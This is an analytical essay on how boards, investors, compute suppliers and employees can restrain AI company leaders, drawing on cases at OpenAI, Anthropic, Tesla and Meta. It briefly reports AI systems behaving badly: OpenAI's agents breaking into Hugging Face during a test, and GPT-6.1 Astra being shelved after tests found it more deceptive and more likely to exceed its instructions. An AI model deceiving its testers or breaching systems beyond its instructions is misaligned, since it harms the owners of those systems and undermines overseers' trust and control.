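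The committee had the power to delay a release before the restructuring, and OpenAI (2025) described that power in February 2025. OpenAI listed Altman as a member of the committee when Kolter joined, but he has since left. Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, told Route Fifty (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025) that he expected the committee to have a "pretty active role" under the new agreement.

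State law may also help directors who want to delay a release. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that violating California's AI safety law, SB 53, could cost a company millions of dollars. OpenAI could easily pay that, but its directors also have a duty to make a good-faith effort to see that the company obeys the law, so a director who objects to a release on legal grounds is harder to ignore than one who is just uneasy about it.

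A company can weaken this check by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with SB 53, which Not For Private Gain considers narrower and weaker than the *Preparedness Framework*. For example, the new framework applies mainly to models that people outside OpenAI can use.

### Whether the committee has overruled management

The committee is not publicly known to have overruled Altman or his managers. The closest examples are two formal requests for a delay, which Kolter said nobody resisted. He also said that the committee had delayed models "many other times" by asking for more information. He testified in May 2026, before OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

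OpenAI has described the precautions it took over GPT-6 Astra as the company's own. In August it had preliminary evidence that the model might be very dangerous if hackers used it. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had temporarily slowed down to improve its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

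OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached that level, but hadn't done so by the time of the announcement. Nobody has reported that the committee tried to stop the release.

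OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). CBS News also presented the decision as the company's choice in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

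Managers may have decided that the model wasn't good enough. They may also have held it back because they expected the committee to stop it, in which case the committee's power had an effect without being used. Or the committee may have objected in private. Outsiders can't tell whether a committee that never refuses has no reason to or is afraid to.

OpenAI could publish how often the committee has asked for a delay and whether managers disagreed. Not For Private Gain called for this information in the company's first annual report on its mission. Christiano wrote that people should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can't yet judge his committee that way.

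### Why a delay may work better than a dismissal

A board can demand data, delay a release, or limit who may use a model. A popular leader will find it harder to organise a staff revolt against these measures than against being fired, because staff have much less to lose from them.

Suppose a company is worth $800 billion and delaying a model by four weeks would cost it $200 million. Dismissing the chief executive would create a 10% chance of the company losing half its value, an expected loss of $40 billion. For an engineer with $5 million in shares, the expected loss would be $250,000 from the dismissal but only $1,250 from the delay. She might sign a letter to prevent the dismissal, but she probably wouldn't threaten to resign over the delay.

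A board's threat to delay a release is more believable than a threat to dismiss the chief executive. If the directors think that releasing a model early would do $1 billion of harm, they will accept a delay that costs the company $200 million to prevent it. They won't dismiss the chief executive if doing so would cost $40 billion, and the chief executive knows this. A board that can only dismiss the chief executive therefore has little influence over anything short of a disaster.

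A delay is also easier to reverse than a dismissal. If the committee was wrong to worry, the company can release the model a month later, but a dismissed founder may start a rival company in that time. Asking for data is milder still, because the chief executive can end the delay by answering, and the directors learn something whether or not they were right to worry.

These powers can also make it easier to justify dismissing a chief executive. If he refuses to give the committee its test results, or releases a model the committee has halted, the directors have a recent reason they can explain to staff in one sentence. Researchers who like the founder may still think he should have handed over the results.

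However, smaller powers work only if the chief executive complies, so the board must be willing to take stronger action if he doesn't. They also do little against dishonesty, because a delay to gather more data doesn't help if the data are false. A veto over releases may also come too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before their release, so a committee also needs the power to stop training or testing.

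The committee may also overuse its powers, and staff who would accept one delay may not accept ten. Directors can reduce this problem by saying in advance which results they need before approving a model.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

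Still, if a chief executive who signed the accord objects to an outside auditor, directors can point to the signature. How much the auditor helps them will depend on who hires it. A safety auditor needs the same protection as a listed company's financial auditor. American law makes a committee of directors responsible for hiring the financial auditor, so that it doesn't depend on the managers whose accounts it checks.

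OpenAI said its four outside assessors were a way to meet its commitments under the accord, and thezvi finds that plausible. But a voluntary accord can't help much if a company's chief executive loses interest in it. Fan and Nguyen instead propose changing corporate law to require the boards of AI start-ups to have a safety committee. A founder could then no longer go without a committee, but one who controls the votes could still choose its members.

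### A board that has lost trust in its chief executive

Imagine an AI company with 1,000 employees and seven directors, including the chief executive. He told the board that an outside laboratory had finished testing a model before its release. The laboratory has now told one director that it hadn't finished, and the board has notes on two similar incidents. Four directors no longer trust him, and a fifth is unsure.

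Their first step should be to require the laboratory to report directly to them and to delay the next release until it does. If the chief executive cooperates from then on, they may be able to keep him. If he interferes with the reports, they will have a stronger case for dismissing him. Before they do, they should have:

- Evidence of two or three specific incidents, which they can describe without exposing a confidential source.
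- The chief executive's answer to each accusation.
- Five votes, so that one person's change of mind won't reverse the decision, and a lawyer's advice on how to hold a valid vote.
- An interim chief executive who has read the evidence and will defend the decision in front of the staff.
- Enough cash and computing power under contract to last at least six months.
- A plan for any pending sale of employees' shares.
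- An agreed list of concessions to ask for if they have to take him back.

They can't get all this without telling some people beforehand:

| When | Whom to tell | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before | The board's own lawyer and technical adviser | They need time to check the evidence |
| Two weeks before | The interim chief executive | The board needs time to find someone else if this person refuses |
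| Two days before | Two or three senior researchers | They can warn the board if the evidence isn't convincing |
| The evening before | The largest investor and the main supplier of computing power | They can prepare to reassure others but have little time to organise against the board |
| At the meeting | The chief executive | He can respond before the vote |
| Within an hour of the vote | All the staff | They should hear the reasons from the board before they hear the leader's version |

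The chief executive should answer the accusations during the investigation, but the directors need not tell him that they are considering dismissal. Withholding this isn't entirely candid, and they should expect him to complain about it.

The case for secrecy is that leaks are likely even if everybody is fairly trustworthy. If each person independently has a 5% chance of leaking the plan, the chance of a leak is 23% when 5 people know and 64% when 20 do. A chief executive who finds out can call investors, lobby an undecided director or try to identify the board's sources. OpenAI's directors had exactly the four votes they needed in 2023, so they had good reason to fear losing one. Directors of a listed company must also be careful about telling investors anything that could move the share price.

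A board that consults people before dismissing a CEO gives them a chance to become allies. Fan and Nguyen note Brockman's statement that Murati was the only manager who knew about Altman's dismissal in advance. When she turned against the dismissal, OpenAI's board had no other senior manager ready to explain it.

Consultation also tests the board's judgement. If the researchers the directors trust most read the evidence and still want the chief executive to stay, the rest of the staff will probably agree with them. It is much better for the board to learn this before the vote than after it.

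How widely directors should consult before dismissing a chief executive depends mainly on how secure their votes are. If the board in this example has five firm votes and the chief executive can't replace those directors, a leak would only remove the element of surprise, so the board can consult several people. If it has only four, a leak could stop the dismissal, so the directors should tell only their lawyer until they have won over the fifth director, and use their power to delay releases in the meantime.

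## What investors and commercial partners can do

A board that dismisses a popular chief executive needs the company's main investors to keep funding it, or at least not to campaign for the executive's return. Investors can also restrain a chief executive directly if the company spends more than it earns and must keep raising money from them. In October 2024 OpenAI was on course for $3.6 billion in revenue that year and losses of over $5 billion, according to Deccan Herald.

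### Information, vetoes and board seats

A large investor in a private company often has a contractual right to see its accounts and budget. This right can help the investor discover a cash shortage that the chief executive is hiding, but it is much less useful for discovering a failed safety test unless the contract also covers test results. It also doesn't let the investor make the company act on what the investor learns.

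A consent right, which lets an investor veto listed decisions, is stronger. It is most useful when the company badly wants to do something listed, such as issue new shares, because the investor can then ask for something in return. But these lists mostly cover a company's finances and structure, not its model releases.

A board seat lets an investor choose a director, who votes on everything the board decides, including who runs the company. One director in seven can't dismiss anyone alone, but can question the chief executive and seek support from other directors. Board seats work best at start-ups where investors hold several of them. They achieve little at Meta or SpaceX, where the founder can replace directors, and no investor can elect a director at OpenAI.

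### Payments that depended on OpenAI's restructuring

An investor who pays in stages can withhold later payments until the company keeps its promises, and one with a right to take money back can use it if the company doesn't. OpenAI accepted both kinds of terms in 2024 and 2025.

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not finish converting to a for-profit business within two years. According to Deccan Herald, they could instead renegotiate the valuation. For example, if the valuation were lowered to $100 billion, a $157 million investment would buy about 0.16% of the company instead of about 0.1%.

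In March 2025 the Japanese firm SoftBank committed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, of which other investors could supply up to $10 billion. The first $10 billion was due in April. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, the second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had changed how it divided its profits by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026, and $10 billion if it had not. Missing the deadline could therefore cost OpenAI $20 billion, although Fortune (2025) reported that it could look for other investors to fill the gap.

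OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, about two months before the deadline. SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its investment on December 26, which brought its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

OpenAI's investors used their money to get a commercial change. The company's old structure capped their returns, and the new one gave them ordinary shares with no cap. None of the reported conditions on their investment required safer models. The safety terms in the restructuring came from the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

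The investors required a restructuring that Altman also wanted, and Deccan Herald reported in 2024 that it would grant him equity. The deadline put more pressure on the nonprofit's directors and the attorneys general, who might have slowed him down but knew that a long delay could cost OpenAI $20 billion. The condition may therefore have strengthened Altman's position against them.

Investors could use the same method to make a company more careful. They might pay $10 billion immediately and another $20 billion a year later, on condition that an outside assessor had by then reported on every major model directly to the board's safety committee. Both sides could easily check whether the company had met this condition. But it would work only if the investors were willing to withhold the $20 billion, and it would stop working once they had paid. SoftBank agreed in February 2026 to invest another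 $30 billion in OpenAI, and its announcement, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), mentioned only customary closing conditions.

### Lawsuits in Texas and Delaware

Shareholders can sue a founder who doesn't need anyone's money. They usually sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. In November 2025 Meta's directors settled such a case for $190 million, according to NorthStar Asset Management's *Shareholder Rebuttal to Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Opposition Statement* (2026). Shareholders had accused them of failing to oversee unlawful data practices. The settlement was about 0.01% of Meta's market value, and Zuckerberg kept his voting power.

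Texas lets a company make it very difficult for shareholders to sue on its behalf. Tesla moved there in 2024 and used a 2025 law to require anyone bringing such a suit to hold 3% of its shares, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws* (2025) explains. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion in shares. Richard Tornetta, who challenged Musk's 2018 pay package, owned nine shares. Texas also lets a company refuse to hold a vote on a shareholder's proposal unless the shareholder owns at least $1 million of its stock or 3% of its voting shares, whichever is less.

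In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted against asking the company to drop its 3% ownership threshold for shareholder lawsuits. SpaceX is also a Texas company, so Musk may be able to get similar protection there.

Delaware has no minimum shareholding for most suits of this kind. But shareholders normally have to show that the directors can't judge the claim fairly, which the shareholders of The Trade Desk failed to do. When Delaware narrowed its definition of a controlling stockholder in 2025, it also made most deals between a company and its controlling stockholder easier to defend. Approval by either a committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested shareholders can now be enough. The same changes reduced the range of internal documents that shareholders can demand before they sue.

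Shareholders who sue a founder have the best chance of winning if the founder made a deal with the company that no independent person approved. They are unlikely to win if the founder took a dangerous risk in good faith, because the business judgment rule protects such decisions.

### Refusing to fund, and why investors rarely do

Investors can force out even a founder with a majority of the votes by refusing to put in more money, if the company is short of cash and nobody else will fund it. But a sought-after company can usually find other investors. Axios confirmed that Apple did not take part in OpenAI's 2024 funding round, which was still the largest venture capital deal ever at the time.

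Many investors also back a company because of its founder. OpenAI closed its $6.6 billion round soon after Murati and two senior research leaders announced their departures. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reported that only two of the company's 11 original founders remained, apart from Brockman, who was on leave. Some observers had wondered whether this would deter investors, but the investors went ahead with Altman in charge.

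ITPro reported that OpenAI was in a strong enough position to ask these investors not to fund its rivals. An investor that can't spread its money across several AI companies has more to lose if the one it backs collapses, so it has more reason to keep a leader it thinks is irreplaceable.

An investor who criticises the founder may also lose its place in the next funding round. Suppose it owns 2% of a company, and better oversight would raise the company's value by $2 billion. The investor would gain $40 million. But if it expects to make $300 million from the next round, and criticism creates a 20% chance that the founder will shut it out, speaking up would cost it $60 million on average. It would do better to stay quiet and hope that another investor complains.

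Other investors have no vote to use against the founder, as Amazon and Google have found with their shares in Anthropic.

### Tesla's shareholders and Musk's votes

A founder can also threaten to withhold his work from investors. In January 2024 Musk said that he would be uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, and that he would prefer to build such products outside Tesla if he didn't have them. He had already founded xAI, where he could build them.

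Tesla's board answered in September 2025 with an award of up to 423.7 million shares, divided into 12 parts that are each worth 1% of the company. Particle's *Tesla Investors Approve Musk’s Performance-Tied Pay Worth Up to $1 Trillion* summarises the main terms:

- Tesla's market value has to reach $8.5 trillion for Musk to receive all the shares. Manifest's *Tesla Trillion* (2025) gives the first target as $2 trillion.
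- Tesla also has to meet operating goals, such as delivering 20 million vehicles and putting a million robotaxis and a million humanoid robots to work.
- Musk has to remain chief executive for about seven and a half years before any of the shares are fully his.

Elon Musk can vote the shares in his Tesla award as soon as he earns them, without waiting seven and a half years. If he earns them all, he will hold roughly a quarter of the votes. In an interview that Tesla filed with regulators, Robyn Denholm, Tesla's chair, said the award was "actually about the voting influence" rather than the money.

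Denholm had led the talks over SolarCity in which Tesla's directors refused several of Musk's demands. This time she warned that he would probably leave if shareholders rejected the award, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Cast Votes With Musk’s Future on the Line* (2025). Tesla (2025) told shareholders that the fundamental question was whether they wanted to keep him as chief executive. The company also advertised on social media and the streaming service Paramount+.

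On November 6, 2025, 76.7% of the votes cast by Tesla shareholders were in favour of Elon Musk's pay award. Without insiders' shares, the figure would have been 66.9%, according to an analysis quoted in *Tesla's Shareholders Want Elon to Get Paid* (Ervine, 2025), so Musk's own shares did not decide the result. Most outside votes went to giving him more power, even though the two main firms that advise shareholders on how to vote, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, had opposed the award.

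The shareholders may have been right about their own interests, since they would become far richer if Tesla's value rose to $8.5 trillion, even after giving Musk 12% of the company. But all the goals above are commercial, and Ervine mentions a concern that the award encourages Musk to take excessive risks with self-driving vehicles.

At the same meeting, shareholders voted on whether to authorise the board to invest in xAI. About 1.06 billion votes were in favour and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions. Tesla counts abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025) explains. The vote was only advisory, and in January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI anyway, while some of its shareholders were suing Musk for founding xAI, according to Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion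 in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026).

### Equal voting at Meta

Most of Meta's outside shareholders want to reduce its founder's power. NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm, has proposed equal voting rights 12 years in a row. In its 2026 proposal, the firm asked the board to move to one vote per share within seven years, or within another period the board could justify.

On May 27, 2026, the proposal got about 1.31 billion votes, against 3.65 billion opposed, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). A newsletter writer, corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, recalculated the results without Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes, assuming that he had cast them all against the shareholders' proposals:

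| Proposal | Support among all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| A yearly vote on executives' pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| A report on oversight of the data used in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| An assessment of data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| A report on linking executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

NorthStar Asset Management estimates that 88% of outside shareholder votes supported equal voting at Meta in 2025, nearly as high a share as in 2024. Yet 12 years of proposals have not changed the company's share structure. Shareholders achieved more in 2017, when Facebook abandoned a plan to issue nonvoting shares after they sued over it.

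Equal voting might not make Meta more careful with AI either. Outside shareholders overwhelmingly wanted more power, but most voted against all three of the AI and child safety proposals in the table. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. Some investors may therefore care about AI's dangers but dislike these particular proposals.

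### Suppliers of computing power

A company that supplies computing power has powers similar to an investor's. They are listed here from weakest to strongest:

| What the supplier can do | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor how much computing power the company uses | The supplier runs most of the company's machines | Usage alone doesn't reveal what a model can do |
| Set safety conditions in the contract | Computing power is scarce when they negotiate | Another supplier asks for less |
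| Deliver capacity in stages | The next model needs machines that the supplier hasn't yet delivered | The company already has enough to train it |
| Sue over a broken promise | The promise is specific | The company releases the model before the case ends |
| Refuse to renew the contract, or cut off service if it allows this | The company has nowhere else to go | The supplier can't afford to lose the customer |

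These powers work best against a company that rents most of its computing power from one supplier. They do little against Google, Meta or SpaceX, which run their own data centres.

Microsoft supplies OpenAI and is one of its largest shareholders. After the October 2025 restructuring, it held about 27% of the commercial company, worth around $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). It can't elect directors with that stake, so its influence comes mainly from contracts.

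The agreement gave Microsoft the right to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to Lockwood. Some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until OpenAI achieved AGI, and Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel would verify any claim that it had. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reported that OpenAI's board could previously decide this alone. The directors therefore lost some of their power to limit what a commercial partner could do with the technology.

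The two companies changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, according to Microsoft (2026). OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap.

Microsoft is therefore less able to halt OpenAI's operations by cutting off its servers than it was in 2023, although OpenAI would need time to move so much work to other suppliers. But if OpenAI's staff revolted again, Microsoft could still offer them jobs, as it did in 2023, and the licence would let them keep using OpenAI's models there. Microsoft is therefore better placed to protect a leader from the board than to restrain one. It also has little financial reason to ask for caution, because the value of its stake and the payments from its revenue share generally grow as OpenAI sells more.

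### Whether a stock market listing helps

A listed company has to publish audited accounts, the main risks to its business, its executives' pay and the results of shareholder votes. The public learned the exact terms of the founders' control over Anthropic from the company's prospectus. Listed companies don't have to publish every safety test, but investors can sue under federal law if a company misleads them about something important. Tesla's 3% rule doesn't prevent these suits, because investors bring them over their own losses, not on the company's behalf.

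A falling share price puts less pressure on a founder who controls the votes. Meta lost $214 billion in market value in October 2025 as investors worried about its AI spending and competitive position, according to NorthStar Asset Management. Mark Zuckerberg's share of the loss was around $29 billion, but he did not change course. At the annual meeting seven months later, all the shareholder proposals failed and he set out his plans for AI, Barchart reported.

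A falling share price matters more to a founder who has borrowed against their shares, as Adam Neumann had at WeWork, or whose company needs to sell new shares. But it doesn't necessarily make the founder more cautious, because investors may reward a faster release.

Investors can also lose some of their power when a company lists, because their vetoes and rights to board seats usually end then, and people who buy shares on an exchange can't negotiate individual terms. SoftBank could make $20 billion depend on a restructuring, but someone who buys Anthropic's shares on the Nasdaq pays the full price immediately. Where founders control the votes, a listing therefore mostly adds disclosure. Investors who want safety conditions have the best chance of getting them while the company is still private and needs their money.

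## What employees can do

Employees can threaten to withhold their work from a founder-CEO, much as investors can withhold money. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used this threat against the board to bring Altman back. The threat is effective because few people can do the work. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's essay from early 2025, cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the best researchers has since pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

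Staff have seldom used this power to restrain a leader, though they have tried several ways of influencing their companies.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work.

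| What an employee can do | Exit or voice | Main risk to the employee | How it might restrain a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resign | Exit | Losing salary and unvested shares | The company loses skills that it can't easily replace |
| Object inside the company | Voice | Losing the leader's goodwill | Managers can change course without a public defeat |
| Write openly | Voice | Dismissal | Officials, customers and future recruits learn about the problem |
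| Report to the authorities | Voice | Retaliation that is hard to prove | Officials may be able to investigate or refuse consent |
| Vote formally | Voice | Little, if the ballot is secret | The result can bind the company |

Managers pay more attention to complaints from employees who could easily leave. But those who care most about a problem are often the first to go, as Dario Amodei's group was at OpenAI, and that leaves fewer people inside to complain about it.

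Hirschman also noticed that leaving doesn't protect anyone from a harm that affects everybody. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a town where the public schools are bad. Similarly, a researcher who thinks her company may cause a catastrophe will be no safer after she resigns, so she may stay in the hope of preventing it. Hirschman warned that this reason for staying grows stronger as the organisation gets worse, so people may stay long after they should have left.

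The order of these steps also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* warns that an employee who complains internally and later blows the whistle anonymously is easy to identify, because the company will remember the complaint. Objecting internally is usually the mildest step, but it can make a later report to the authorities more dangerous.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

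Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he had nearly $2 million at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024. Within days OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox found his signature on company documents from 2023 that allowed it. Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage led OpenAI to reverse a policy that Altman had at least formally approved. The change made it safer to criticise him but didn't limit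 his power to make decisions.

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Don't use agreements or threats to people's vested shares to stop criticism about risks.
- Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
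- Support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there all stayed anonymous. The signers named no executive, and it is hard to find a company decision that the letter changed. OpenAI had already dropped its exit terms, and VentureBeat noted that it had announced its new Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter. Later legislation addresses some of the letter's demands.

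### Pacing the Frontier

A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement launched on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signers at launch. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

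Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Amodei, several of his co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Signing it therefore meant agreeing with company leaders rather than opposing them, and the leaders gave up little by supporting it because it did not bind them.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, relays a count of signers from each company on the first evening. They came to 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, using rough staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 97% of a much smaller OpenAI had signed the letter to restore Altman. The comparison exaggerates the difference in support, because the organisers of the 2026 statement seem to have concentrated on senior people.

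OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, and *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) links this partly to growing concern among staff. But two days after the statement came out, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman saying that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause. That breach, by OpenAI's own agents, would have been a good reason to pause even if nobody had signed the statement.

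### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, with a post on X accusing Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of acting irresponsibly. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up those shares made his warning more believable, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but feared that competition would eventually make it cut corners.

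Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported some of Coxon's claims while still working there. None of the three called for Amodei's removal. Coxon mainly criticised a race between companies, which Amodei has also criticised.

Four days after the post, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised outside assessors more access to Anthropic. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Coxon may have hastened these promises, but he doesn't deserve all the credit. Amodei had already signed the July statement, and in August the research group METR had published a frightening report on the Hugging Face break-in.

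David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in The Atlantic in early October. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that OpenAI had succeeded through trial and error but now needed the layers of backup and slow planning found in nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers. Neither Robinson's criticism, as Constantin reports it, nor OpenAI's reply was about Altman personally, and OpenAI did not announce reversing any decision.

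### Decisions that staff helped to change

OpenAI's researchers got a clearer result from Greg Brockman. Curi reports that he dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry after some researchers openly criticised the group. Staff also say they helped persuade OpenAI to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. But OpenAI attributes its policy positions to what it sees in its own technology, and some executives had begun to accept that regulation was coming anyway. The donation is better evidence of employee influence, but it did not involve a decision about releasing a model.

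Former employees have also helped restrain Altman by going to the authorities. In April 2025, nine of them joined other experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, according to Goldman (2025). In May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

Others were pressing for the same thing, including Elon Musk through his lawsuit, so nobody can say how much the nine contributed. If they succeeded, it was because the attorneys general had legal power over the restructuring, so nobody had to organise a strike or find hundreds of people willing to resign.

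### Why staff rarely restrain a leader

The pending share sale gave OpenAI's employees a financial reason to support Altman in 2023, and employees who oppose a leader over safety usually put the value of their own shares at risk. Suppose an engineer owns $3 million in shares, and a slower launch schedule would reduce the company's value by 10%. She would lose $300,000, while the benefit of a safer model would go to everyone in the world. Coxon and Kokotajlo were willing to accept losses of this kind, but a leader can expect most employees to be less willing.

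Employees also fear losing their jobs. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story published in Hindustan Times, reports that the company suspected them of leaking secrets about its models' design to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Security staff had asked the three to unlock their phones and found that some used disappearing messages.

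OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it hadn't fired them for raising concerns. They deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. Balesni and Korbak had both helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had campaigned inside OpenAI against designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. He said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt.

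Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the dismissals may frighten other staff either way. An employee who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired may avoid outside researchers altogether. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns.

The three researchers wrote to OpenAI urging it to keep working with outside assessors, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni had worried that the company would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of its four outside assessors.

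Some people were cautious about signing even a statement that their employers supported. Of the 1,134 people who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by its launch, 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They may have had reasons other than fear of retaliation, such as avoiding online abuse. By Helen Toner's account, fear of retaliation helped Altman in 2023.

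A third cause is that doubters leave and people who believe in the company replace them. In a company of 100, for example, 30 people might doubt the leader, and a protest might need 20 doubters to start. If 15 doubters resign and believers take their jobs, the 15 who remain are too few to start the protest, even though nobody has changed their mind. The Brookings essay urges staff to resist hiring only "true believers" for this reason, but people who think AI companies are reckless are also less likely to apply.

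Information about risks is scattered too. In November 2023 every OpenAI employee learned at about the same time that the board had dismissed Altman. But when a model fails a safety test, only a small team may know, and confidentiality rules may prevent its members from telling anyone else. Coxon, who was working at Anthropic, has described METR's report on OpenAI's agents as a shock, and he learned what it contained because OpenAI had let outsiders investigate and publish.

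Finally, people worried about the same danger often want different things. "Bring Altman back" was a simple demand that the board could accept or refuse. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's warning, which more than 150 million people had viewed within two days, didn't explain what anyone should do about it. If 40% of worried employees want outside audits, 35% want slower training and 25% want a new chief executive, no demand has majority support. The leader can grant whichever is easiest to meet and lose very little of the other employees' goodwill.

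Asking for less attracts more signatures. thezvi thinks "Pacing the Frontier" went about as far as it could without losing important signers. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, objected that it played down the danger, and both of them may be right.

The dispute over Brockman's donation had few of these problems. The donation was public, everybody knew what the critics wanted, and cancelling it didn't reduce the value of anyone's shares. Employees who want to restrain a leader should therefore look for a demand that is just as clear. For example, they could ask the company not to release a model until the board's safety committee has received an outside assessor's report.

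### What whistleblower law protects

California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with responsibility inside the company. The largest developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company, and regularly pass their reports to directors. These reports could help a board that gets most of its information from the chief executive.

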